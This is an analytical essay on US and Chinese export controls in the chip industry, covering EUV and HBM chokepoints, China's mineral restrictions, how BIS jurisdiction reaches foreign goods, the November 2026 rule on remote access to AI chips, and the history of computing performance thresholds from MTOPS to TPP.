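Targets of export controls adapt by stockpiling, smuggling, finding new suppliers and making better use of what they have. Chinese companies bought large numbers of the slower Nvidia processors that the first US rules still allowed. Lind and Mastanduno quote an expert who estimated that a job needing 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors might need 3,000 or more of the H800s made for China. The substitution worked, but it took more chips and more electricity.

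Some of Lind and Mastanduno's evidence concerns weak enforcement, not the loss of a chokepoint. Smuggling Nvidia processors past customs evades the controls, but it leaves China dependent on Nvidia. Lind and Mastanduno also suggest that scarcity may speed up Chinese innovation, which is hard to establish because China was already spending heavily on self-sufficiency in chips long before 2022. Their strongest point concerns how long the advantage lasts. Farrell and Newman claim only that hubs resist change in the short to medium term, so both sides can be right. The disagreement that matters for policy is whether a replacement will arrive before the advantage has served its purpose.

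The Soviet case suggests that it also matters what the chips are for. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency found Soviet keystroke recorders hidden in electric typewriters at the American embassy in Moscow. Some dated from the mid-1970s, and their advanced circuits impressed the agency's engineers. Soviet industry could not mass-produce chips competitively, but a spy agency needs only a few and can accept a very poor yield. A country that wants tens of thousands of AI processors cannot accept such a poor yield so easily.

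A government must also decide whether to use its leverage or save it. Fishman explains that if Washington wants to weaken China's AI industry, it should restrict chip sales now, but if it wants to deter an invasion of Taiwan, it should let China become more dependent on American chips and threaten to cut it off later. Either policy can be sensible, but each undermines the other.

### EUV machines and memory

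EUV machines pass the first test, since ASML is the only supplier. The second is less clear, because SMIC has instead used DUV scanners and repeated exposures to make chips at 7 nm and 5 nm. Lind and Mastanduno report that SMIC's yields were much lower than TSMC's as of September 2025, which makes this substitute costly.

ASML took 13 years to get from an EUV prototype to mass production, which gives a rough idea of how long it would take to build a replacement. A follower could be quicker because it knows that EUV works and can recruit experienced engineers. Huawei has hired former ASML employees for an equipment research centre that has, or plans to have, about 30,000 staff. But a Chinese toolmaker could be slower, because many of ASML's specialised suppliers may be unable or unwilling to sell to it.

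The Netherlands has direct legal authority over ASML, and the United States claims authority over advanced lithography equipment even when the American contribution is very small. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed to restrict sales only "under significant duress". Although EUV is a strong technical chokepoint, it is therefore weaker politically.

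An embargo on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has to cover two South Korean suppliers, Samsung and SK hynix, and one American supplier, Micron, because each can quickly take business from the others. Slower memory is a poor substitute, but China already has a DRAM maker, CXMT, that it can build on. For these reasons, China will probably find HBM easier to replace than EUV, though the public evidence does not support a firm date for when it will do so.

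The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, after Chinese companies had bought large amounts. The US has direct authority over Micron, but it reaches Samsung and SK hynix mainly through the American technology in their factories. As of September 2025, South Korea had not adopted matching controls. In late November 2026, BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* (2026) reported that South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers had suspended some shipments to China after new US rules. The report names no companies, so it is weak evidence of how far the chipmakers complied.

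The current memory shortage makes such restrictions easier to accept. A supplier that has already sold all its HBM to other customers loses little by refusing Chinese orders. If demand falls, the same restriction will cost it more, and South Korea's government will have a stronger reason to object.

EUV and HBM controls also take effect at different speeds. A factory keeps the scanners it already owns, so a ban on new ones mostly limits its future growth, unless it also loses spare parts and maintenance. Each additional AI processor needs its own memory, so a ban on HBM starts to limit processor production as soon as stockpiles run out.

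### China's minerals

China also has chokepoints. They are in materials, which factories use up continuously, so they resemble the HBM controls more than the EUV ones. In *The Weaponized World Economy*, published in Foreign Affairs, Farrell and Newman accept that the United States now faces other powers with this kind of leverage.

China has restricted exports of two groups of minerals that are easy to confuse. The first is gallium, germanium and antimony, which the headline of Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) wrongly calls rare earths. Manufacturers use gallium in power electronics and radio chips, and germanium in infrared optics, optical fibre and some chips. China began restricting gallium exports in August 2023 and banned sales of all three to the United States in December 2024, apparently in retaliation for new American chip controls. The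 second group is rare earths, which are metals important for magnets, among other things. China introduced controls on seven of them in April 2025 and expanded the controls in October.

The October rule covered products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). A $10,000 device with $10 worth of these materials would have reached the threshold. China was trying to control goods made in other countries, as the United States does with some of its own rules.

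China's position varies by mineral. It produced 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium in 2025, according to US Geological Survey estimates reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It also refines roughly 90 per cent of rare earths. But it mined only 36 per cent of the world's antimony, so mining alone does not give it a chokepoint there. It was the largest producer of germanium metal, though the Survey did not give its share.

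The controls hurt because substitutes were scarce. Gallium prices rose sharply after August 2023. Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reports that the later ban caused shortages in the United States and led some companies to route shipments through third countries. *How to Break China's Minerals Chokehold* (Freymann, 2025) describes purchasing managers in North America, Europe and East Asia scrambling within weeks of the April 2025 rare-earth controls. The rare-earth controls also helped push Washington to back down in that year's trade war.

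A typical rare-earth mine takes nine years to reach production. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the United States could break China's hold on the supply chain in two years. Chinese gallium may be quicker to replace, because producers extract gallium as a by-product of aluminium refining and do not need a new mine. Even so, as of November 2025, Western gallium and germanium projects were not expected to reach large-scale production within a year.

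China loses little revenue when it stops selling rare earths. It earned $3.4 billion from exports of rare earths and magnets in 2024, which Fishman compares with an American estimate that losing 30 per cent of the supply of one rare earth, neodymium, would cut US output by more than $600 billion. The second figure depends on how well companies could adapt to a shortage. The comparison also leaves out retaliation. After China expanded its export controls in October 2025, President Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software.

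The two countries agreed a truce soon afterwards, and China suspended several of its measures for a year. In November 2026, it extended the suspensions for only two months:

| Chinese measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences to export gallium, germanium and antimony | In force |
| Ban on selling these three minerals to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on supplying US military users | In force |
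| October 2025 expansion of rare-earth controls | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The January dates roughly match the expiry of the wider trade truce on 10 January. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said that China had extended a pause without dismantling its system of controls. Officials can still delay or refuse a licence while the ban is suspended. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China extended the rare-earth pause while negotiating a longer-lasting trade deal.

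China's minerals pass the four tests best where it has a near-monopoly, as with gallium and refined rare earths. The suspension does not immediately weaken that position, since a government can keep its leverage by threatening to use it. But each short extension reminds buyers that supplies could stop, which gives them a reason to stockpile and to pay more for minerals from elsewhere.

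## What an export control reaches: goods, uses, users and foreign factories

In the chip industry, the legal power that a chokepoint requires comes mostly from export controls. These laws require a licence for certain exports. Officials can approve an application, refuse it or attach conditions, and they usually announce in advance whether they are inclined to approve or refuse.

A tariff, by contrast, taxes imports. In January 2026, the United States used both measures on the same class of AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of dual-use items, moved applications to sell certain processors to China from a "presumption of denial" to case-by-case review. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the government raised tariffs on chips that met the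 same performance thresholds at the same time. Under one of the licence conditions that BIS set out in the Federal Register, a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States.

A sanction targets a person, company or country. It can freeze assets or forbid nearly all dealings with the target, including payments that involve no goods. An investment restriction controls money and ownership, such as a foreign purchase of a chip company or an American fund's stake in one abroad. Journalists often use "sanction" for both of these and for export controls. The CyberScoop headline *Commerce sanctions Chinese firms*, for instance, refers to additions to the Entity List, which is an export control. Sellers need a licence to ship American technology to a firm on that list, but the listing does not freeze the firm's bank account.

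### The four questions

A US licensing officer asks what is being shipped, where it is going, who will use it, and for what purpose.

Export controls apply first to items on the Commerce Control List, which describes each item and gives each entry a code. An Nvidia H100 processor falls under entry 3A090, which covers advanced chips, and a server built around it falls under 4A090. An office chair is not on the list, so it can usually be shipped without a licence.

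BIS sorts countries into groups. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A seller can normally send an H100 to a German company in Germany without a licence but needs one to send it to China.

The third question is who the user is. BIS adds an organisation to the Entity List when it has "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the organisation acts against American security or foreign policy interests. Nettrix, a Chinese company, is on the list for its alleged work on supercomputers. A part that another Chinese buyer could import without a licence may therefore need one if Nettrix orders it.

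American financial sanctions automatically extend to any company at least 50 per cent owned by sanctioned parties, but the Entity List traditionally covered only the organisations it named. In September 2025, BIS introduced an "Affiliates Rule" that applied the same 50 per cent test to the Entity List. It suspended the rule that November as part of a trade deal with China (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). The suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026, though BIS appears to have extended it.

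For advanced chips, BIS also looks at where the user has its headquarters. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply these chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips are delivered elsewhere, such as to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. BIS repeated this requirement in guidance in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*.

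The fourth question concerns end-use controls, which can require a licence for an item that would otherwise not need one. The headings in CustomsMobile's *Part 744—Control Policy*, a copy of the regulations, include nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological weapons uses. An exporter might not need a licence to send an ordinary pump to a brewery, but might need one if it knows that a buyer wants the pump for a nuclear weapons programme. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability of such a use, so an exporter cannot avoid the control by ignoring obvious warning signs.

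### How American law follows goods abroad

The four questions apply only if an item is "subject to" the US Export Administration Regulations. Goods exported from the United States remain subject to the regulations abroad. If a distributor in Malaysia sells an American-made server to a buyer in Vietnam, the sale is a re-export and may need an American licence, even though both companies are foreign.

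The regulations also cover in-country transfers, which are changes of end use or end user within one foreign country. According to Crowell & Moring, BIS fined the German engineering company Exyte $1.5 million in January 2026 because its Shanghai affiliate had caused an illegal transfer of about $2.8 million worth of semiconductor-related items.

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product containing American parts falls outside American jurisdiction if the controlled American content is a small enough share of its value. The limit has long been 25 per cent for most destinations and 10 per cent for a few embargoed ones. A $100,000 Japanese machine with $5,000 worth of controlled American parts would usually be exempt, but BIS can remove the exemption for sensitive items.

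The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) covers certain foreign goods made with American technology or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. This gives the United States power over foundries, because they all rely on some American tools or software. For example, BIS added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in total, to the Entity List and applied a version of the FDPR to them. Any foundry making chips for them then needed an American licence to deliver those chips (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*).

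BIS has a separate FDPR for advanced computing chips, and that rule now applies worldwide. It lets American officials regulate a processor that travels from a Taiwanese foundry to a Malaysian data centre without entering the United States. The chip stays under US jurisdiction even after an assembler builds it into a foreign-made server.

### Seventy years of statutes, and what to read

The Export Control Act of 1949 let the president restrict exports to keep scarce goods at home, support foreign policy and protect national security. Congress replaced it with the Export Administration Act of 1969, which gave more weight to trade, and replaced that in 1979 with another act of the same name. The 1979 act had an expiry date, and Congress repeatedly let it lapse. From August 2001 until 2018, presidents kept the export regulations in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act,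 a 1977 law meant for national emergencies.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 restored a permanent statutory basis for the export-control system, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cites it as the authority for its rules. The act matters in current disputes because BIS can regulate only what Congress has authorised.

BIS's online licensing guidance is a good place for a beginner to start. It covers jurisdiction first, then the item, the country, and the end use and user. For the policy, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* is a better starting point, since it follows the chip controls from 2018 and explains the Chinese industrial plans they respond to. Hugo Meijer's *Trading with the Enemy* (2016) is a history of how the United States made its export-control policy towards China. It is useful background on the policy's origins, but it predates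 the 2018 act and the chip controls, so it is not a guide to the current rules.

### The rule of November 2026

The most important recent change is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Accounts of it give different dates because BIS announced the rule on 15 November, released the text for public inspection on the 16th and published it in the Federal Register on the 19th. It took effect on publication (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Because it is an "interim final" rule, companies must already obey it while BIS collects comments until January 2027. Readers searching the text will find "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where most people would write "artificial intelligence", because of a recent executive order.

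Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best AI chips had three other ways to get computing power, and BIS used a different control for each, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). They could rent chips in a foreign data centre, obtain smuggled ones through a third country, or design their own and have a foreign foundry make them.

#### Data centres with Chinese customers

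The first control, in section 744.24 of the regulations, concerns rented chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips or servers are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. The limit is an "aggregate" total processing performance of 12 million, or roughly 760 H100s. BIS will judge applications case by case.

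The limit applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones that share work as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a cluster between two buildings. Indirect customers also count. If a Singaporean company rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese firm, the supplier may need a licence even though the data centre has no direct Chinese customer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that BIS also mentions customers who only provide AI models to such a firm, which could cover many businesses.

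BIS expects suppliers to find out how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Foreign operators therefore have a practical reason to answer, since a supplier is unlikely to risk a sale without the information.

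An exception covers "commercial recommender systems", which are tools used only to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. It applies only if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese video company could rent chips abroad to choose which clips to show its users, but the exception would not cover training a chatbot on the same chips.

Data centres that already provided "significant" compute to such companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, if they want to continue, and applying by then is not enough. BIS does not define "significant" here and threatens only "future export restrictions" against those who miss the deadline. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift.

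#### Five countries and the Emirates

The second control, aimed at smuggling, now requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the user is. BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high in these countries and can add others to the list. In reviewing applications, it will consider American security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how far its government cooperates on enforcement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

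Recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports identifying the parties, products and quantities. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, though a Malaysian competitor would need one. The exemption does not cover the data-centre control, so the American company still needs a licence if it rents too much compute to Chinese customers.

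The United Arab Emirates gets easier terms. Most shipments of advanced chips there need a licence, but BIS presumes it will approve them, and none is needed if the recipient and all the end users are on a list of approved organisations. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes this as a new requirement, while Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) treats it as a continuation of terms that BIS introduced in July. The second account is probably right, because BIS announced in July that it was easing controls on the Emirates, and its summary of the November rule lists only the other five countries as new.

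#### Foundries and packagers

The third control applies to companies that make or package chips for others. A foundry knows a chip's layout but may not know where the finished product will go. Since January 2025, foundries and packagers have had to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre processor unless they can show otherwise. They can do so if BIS has approved the designer, if the designer meets the criteria for "authorised" status or, in some cases, if a trusted manufacturer or packager vouches for the finished chip's characteristics.

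The November rule restricts the last option for designers with a location or parent company in the five newly controlled countries, China or several dozen other places. These designers must now generally be approved or authorised themselves. Foundries and packagers also need a licence to send a controlled data-centre chip to any country if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised.

This affects some American partners too. Holland & Knight note that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as authorised, because only designers from certain allied countries and Taiwan can. An Israeli company that designs advanced AI chips therefore needs individual approval from BIS, or its foundry needs a licence to deliver them.

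### The AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. Under that rule, suppliers would have needed a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions that depended on which of three tiers a country was in:

| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 close partners | Few limits on buying chips |
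| 2 | Most of the world | Limits on the number of chips |
| 3 | China and other countries under a US arms embargo | Most sales blocked |

A country in the middle tier had a basic quota equivalent to about 50,000 advanced processors. According to TechRepublic's *US Chip Export Rule Proposes Limits to Thwart Chinese GPUs*, a government could double its quota by signing a security agreement with the United States. A company that met certain security requirements could buy up to 320,000 processors over two years. Orders of up to about 1,700 processors per customer per year needed no licence. The rule also controlled the weights of some advanced models, but BIS has now removed that control.

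Companies were supposed to comply from 15 May 2025. That month, after protests from industry and American allies, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The tiers therefore never limited anyone's purchases in practice, although they stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Some reference works from 2025 describe the tiers as current law, and those passages are now out of date.

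The Diffusion Rule would have limited how much compute most countries could accumulate, even if no Chinese company used it. The new controls depend much more on who the customer is. A data centre in Poland, which was in the middle tier, can now buy any number of chips, provided it does not rent too many of them to companies from China or other embargoed countries. The new controls are looser for most of the world, but WilmerHale expect the new limit for Chinese customers to affect more companies than the old threshold would have, because the old one allowed more than twice as much compute without a licence.

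BIS kept the worldwide FDPR for advanced chips, which it had expanded as part of the Diffusion Rule. Without it, the new controls would miss many of the chips they are meant to cover.

### A rented chip in Malaysia

Suppose a Chinese company rents several hundred H100s in a Malaysian data centre. A Taiwanese foundry made the chips, and they have not moved since the operator installed them. Engineers in Shanghai log in, upload their data, train a model and download the weights.

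Arrangements like this are common. In January 2025, the industry analyst Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls* that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of it was for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and other Chinese companies. This was one analyst's estimate, but it helps explain why Malaysia is on the new list.

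The chips have been exported only to Malaysia. The Chinese company has received the results of calculations, and for years BIS did not regard that as an export. BIS advised that a company selling computing capacity was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". On this view, the Chinese company had bought a service.

BIS now avoids this problem by regulating what happens to the chips instead of treating calculation as a good. A supplier needs a licence for the original shipment if it knows at the time of sale that the data centre will rent too many of the chips to Chinese customers. If the operator takes on those customers later, BIS treats the change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a licence even though the chips have not moved or changed owner.

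BIS also claims that part of this was illegal already. Its October 2023 rule required a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. BIS now says that this phrase always covered exports on behalf of a Chinese company that uses more than half of a data centre's compute remotely. The two tests can give different answers, as these examples show:

| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented by one Chinese company | New data-centre control | 2023 rule, as BIS now reads it |
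|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 500 | No licence | No licence |
| 2,000 | 800 | Licence | No licence |
| 600 | 400 | No licence | Licence |

The examples assume that the data centre is not linked to others and has no other customers from embargoed countries. BIS has not made clear whether operators must add separate Chinese customers together. Even in the first case, a supplier would need a licence to send new chips to Malaysia because of the destination, unless the recipient was American.

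The claim about 2023 is the weakest part of BIS's position. In May 2025, BIS warned that supplying chips to data centres that train models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. That would have been an odd warning to give if BIS already thought a licence was needed whenever a Chinese company was the main user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access but that Congress has not passed. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the new rule.

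The requirement at the time of sale is easier to defend than the one for chips already abroad. Officials have long required exporters to get a licence for ordinary goods if they know that the buyer intends a prohibited use, and a data centre that serves Chinese customers can be treated as another such use. For chips already abroad, the regulations define a change of end use as a transfer, which supports BIS, but an operator could argue that its use has not changed, since it rented out compute before and still does. A court would have to decide whether Congress meant the 2018 act to cover those chips.

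The rule covers only exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, which leaves a large gap for chips in American data centres. If the same Chinese company rented the same number of H100s in Virginia, the data-centre control would not require a licence.

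## Performance thresholds for computers and chips

The controls on rented chips, on sales to countries such as Malaysia, and on foundries all apply only to chips above a certain performance threshold. Regulators use thresholds because it is hard to tell from a dual-use product what it will be used for. A computer that simulates car crashes can also simulate warheads, and an exporter cannot see a buyer's intentions, but anyone can check a performance figure. Thresholds also mean that officials don't have to license every laptop.

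A performance threshold can fail in three ways. Ordinary products may become fast enough to exceed it, designers may build products that stay just below it, and buyers may combine many small machines into one large one. American officials faced these problems with computers in the 1990s and again with AI chips from 2022.

### Counting operations

Until the mid-1980s, the United States required approval for nearly every computer sale to a communist country. Mass-produced personal computers made that impractical, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted the requirement for machines such as IBM's PC-XT. For the fastest computers, the United States had agreed with Japan in 1984 to coordinate exports of about ten named models. The US government published no rules for these exports, so manufacturers came to see its decisions as arbitrary. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and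 Burkhart, 1995), a study that the Commerce and Defense departments commissioned from Stanford University, recounts this history.

In 1991, the two governments replaced the list of names with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Engineers calculate a computer's MTOPS from its hardware by estimating how many operations it could perform per second without any delays, and adjusting for the length of the numbers it handles. They don't have to run a program or know what the buyer will do with the machine.

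In January 1996, the United States sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences. Tier 2, which covered much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe, could buy computers of up to 10,000 MTOPS without one. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and lower limits. Tier 4, which included Iran and Iraq, could buy essentially nothing. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, follow most of the later changes. From 1996, the figures below are those for tier 3:

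| Date of decision | Licence required above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| Early 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilian users |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military users, 12,300 for civilian users |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian users |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all users |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose nearly a thousandfold in seven revisions, as GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) points out. It doubled about every 13 months between 1991 and 2002.

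### A test for a defensible threshold

Goodman and colleagues wanted to replace bargaining between industry and government with a method that others could repeat. They argued that controls on computers make sense only if three premises hold:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security need high-performance computers.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on such problems.
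3. The computers have features that make control practical.

A performance threshold has a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the performance of the fastest computer that the target country can get despite controls, either by making it or because officials cannot stop such machines from spreading. A threshold below that level burdens sellers without denying the target anything. The upper bound is the performance needed for the least demanding military application that requires more than the lower bound. A threshold above that level lets the target buy computers powerful enough for that application. If no important application needs more than the lower bound, no defensible threshold exists.

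For mid-1995, Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of applications, in weapons research and development, began at about 7,000, and another, in military operations such as battlefield surveillance, began at about 10,000. A threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 therefore passed the test. But they expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade, which would put it above the starting points of both groups. They recommended a review at least once a year.

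GAO, which audits the government for Congress, objected in *Export Controls* (1998) that the Stanford study offered no empirical evidence that computers at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The study assumed that officials would lose track of a model after two years on the open market, and suggested that tracking became difficult at anywhere from 200 to several thousand units. GAO's survey found that tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions.

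These findings are compatible, because Goodman and colleagues were worried about both foreign competitors and leakage of American machines. But GAO was right that nobody had measured the leakage. The government also ignored part of the study it relied on by setting the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS, well inside the range that Goodman and colleagues called uncontrollable. Officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen the figure. Goodman's reply to GAO is in the appendix to a 1998 U.S. Senate hearing.

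GAO also objected that the study described only American military uses of computers and did not assess what other countries could do with them. A Department of Energy study partly filled this gap in June 1998. It concluded that a new nuclear state would probably build simple weapons, for which personal computers were adequate, while faster machines could help China most because it had nuclear test data for its simulations. A single performance figure therefore could not measure a computer's military value, which depended heavily on the buyer.

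By 1998, the Stanford researchers were less confident in the controls. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) concluded that the controls were still viable but much weaker than before. They found it increasingly difficult to name an extremely important application that a country of concern would be likely to pursue and that would be seriously held back without access to controllable computers.

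### How the MTOPS threshold failed

Ordinary products repeatedly overtook the threshold. When President Clinton visited the computer company Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee complained that its workstations already exceeded the limit. By 2004, most new desktop computers reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, and many therefore exceeded the 1996 limit for Chinese civilian buyers.

Officials tried to keep up by forecasting. In August 2000, they set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS because they expected a 26,000-MTOPS machine to be widely available early the next year. For the 2002 increase, they relied on industry's prediction that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would soon be widely available. GAO contacted the ten companies the government had named as suppliers and found that only Unisys was making such a server. A threshold can therefore rise too fast as well as too slowly,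 especially when the forecast comes from companies that want to sell the product.

Each increase also loosened control over computers with military uses. The Stanford researchers' 1998 study identified 172 military applications that had run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). Of these, 47 had run on machines between 20,000 MTOPS, the old limit for civilian buyers, and 28,000, the new one. In justifying the increase, the government discussed only 22 applications. Some of the 47 may have been able to run on slower machines, but officials had not checked.

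There is less evidence about products built to stay below the threshold. Some computers of the 1990s had room for extra processor boards. A manufacturer could sell a Russian company a half-empty machine rated at 6,000 MTOPS without a licence, and the buyer could later add boards to reach 12,000. GAO asked government agencies in 1998 for cases of such illegal upgrades, and they provided none. Officials could have closed this loophole by rating each machine at the highest performance it could reach, an option the Stanford researchers discussed.

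Clusters were harder to control. By May 1999, people had linked readily available computers into systems of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the government set the following year. A research centre in India, a tier 3 country, had its own cluster. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". GAO concluded in 2000 that the controls were ineffective because they covered only individual machines.

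That conclusion was too strong. Clustering made the threshold less effective, but buyers who relied on it still needed extra time and skill. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were easier to build than to operate, because staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand without a manufacturer's software. In October 2001, the Defense Department found that clusters did not match single high-performance computers. GAO itself objected to the 2002 increase partly because it would let countries of concern buy machines that they had struggled to build.

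MTOPS was also a poor measure of what a computer could do. It depended heavily on the processor's clock speed and ignored how long the machine took to fetch data from memory. A computer's actual performance could differ from its MTOPS rating by a factor of two. In December 2005, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of countries that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, adopted "adjusted peak performance" instead. This measure counts additions and multiplications on numbers at least 64 bits long, which suits scientific simulations. AI chips do most of their work on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so regulators needed another measure for them.

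### Total processing performance

For AI chips, BIS uses total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Nvidia's H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. It can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations, so multiplying that number by 8 gives almost the same result. A manufacturer therefore can't change a chip's rating by choosing a different kind of operation. The "dense" figure on a data sheet is the right one for this calculation. Manufacturers often advertise a figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip many of the calculations.

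The October 2022 rule used this product before BIS named it TPP. A chip needed a licence for China if it reached 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's older A100 processor, with a rating of 4,992 and a connection speed of 600 gigabytes a second, narrowly met both thresholds.

Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could avoid it with a chip that failed to meet one. For the Chinese market it designed the H800, which kept the H100's processing performance but had a connection speed of 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. The slower connections mattered mainly when many chips worked together on one model, and software can reduce the slowdown. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

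In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection speed and added performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its processor dies in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if it met any of these conditions:

| TPP | Performance density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence required |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence required |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Licence required, but an exception available after notifying BIS |
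| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Licence required, but an exception available after notifying BIS |

Performance density addresses the clustering problem. Suppose a designer cuts an H100 into four equal chips, which a buyer could join again. Each has a TPP of 3,956, below the 4,800 threshold, but also a quarter of the original area. Its performance density is therefore still 15,824 ÷ 814, or 19.4, so it still needs a licence. To avoid the licence requirement, the designer has to spread the same performance over much more silicon, which is more expensive.

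The new rule covered the H800, so Nvidia designed the H20, evidently to fit the regulation. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. If its die has the same area as the H100's, its density is about 2.9, just under the 3.2 threshold. The H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, so the rule still made Nvidia sell a much weaker processor.

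### The limit on high-bandwidth memory

The 2022 and 2023 thresholds also allowed a Chinese company to design its own AI processor and import the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it needed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added a control on HBM, which companies had to comply with from 31 December 2024.

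Under this control, BIS requires a licence for any memory stack with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its area. An HBM3E stack delivers about 1,200 gigabytes a second from roughly 120 square millimetres, or 10 per square millimetre, which is five times the limit. To sell a version just below the threshold, a manufacturer would have to cut the bandwidth by about 80 per cent, which would remove most of the reason to buy HBM.

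BIS set this limit low enough to cover every HBM stack then in production, so it worked more like a ban on HBM than a performance threshold. However, it did not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, so this rule still allowed HBM to enter China without a licence as part of the H20.

### Twelve million TPP

The limit on rented compute in the November 2026 rule is a threshold for whole data centres. Dividing it by the TPP of one H100 gives the number of chips:

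12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

A foreign data centre can therefore provide Chinese customers with up to 758 H100s without its supplier needing a licence under this control. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's figure of about 750.

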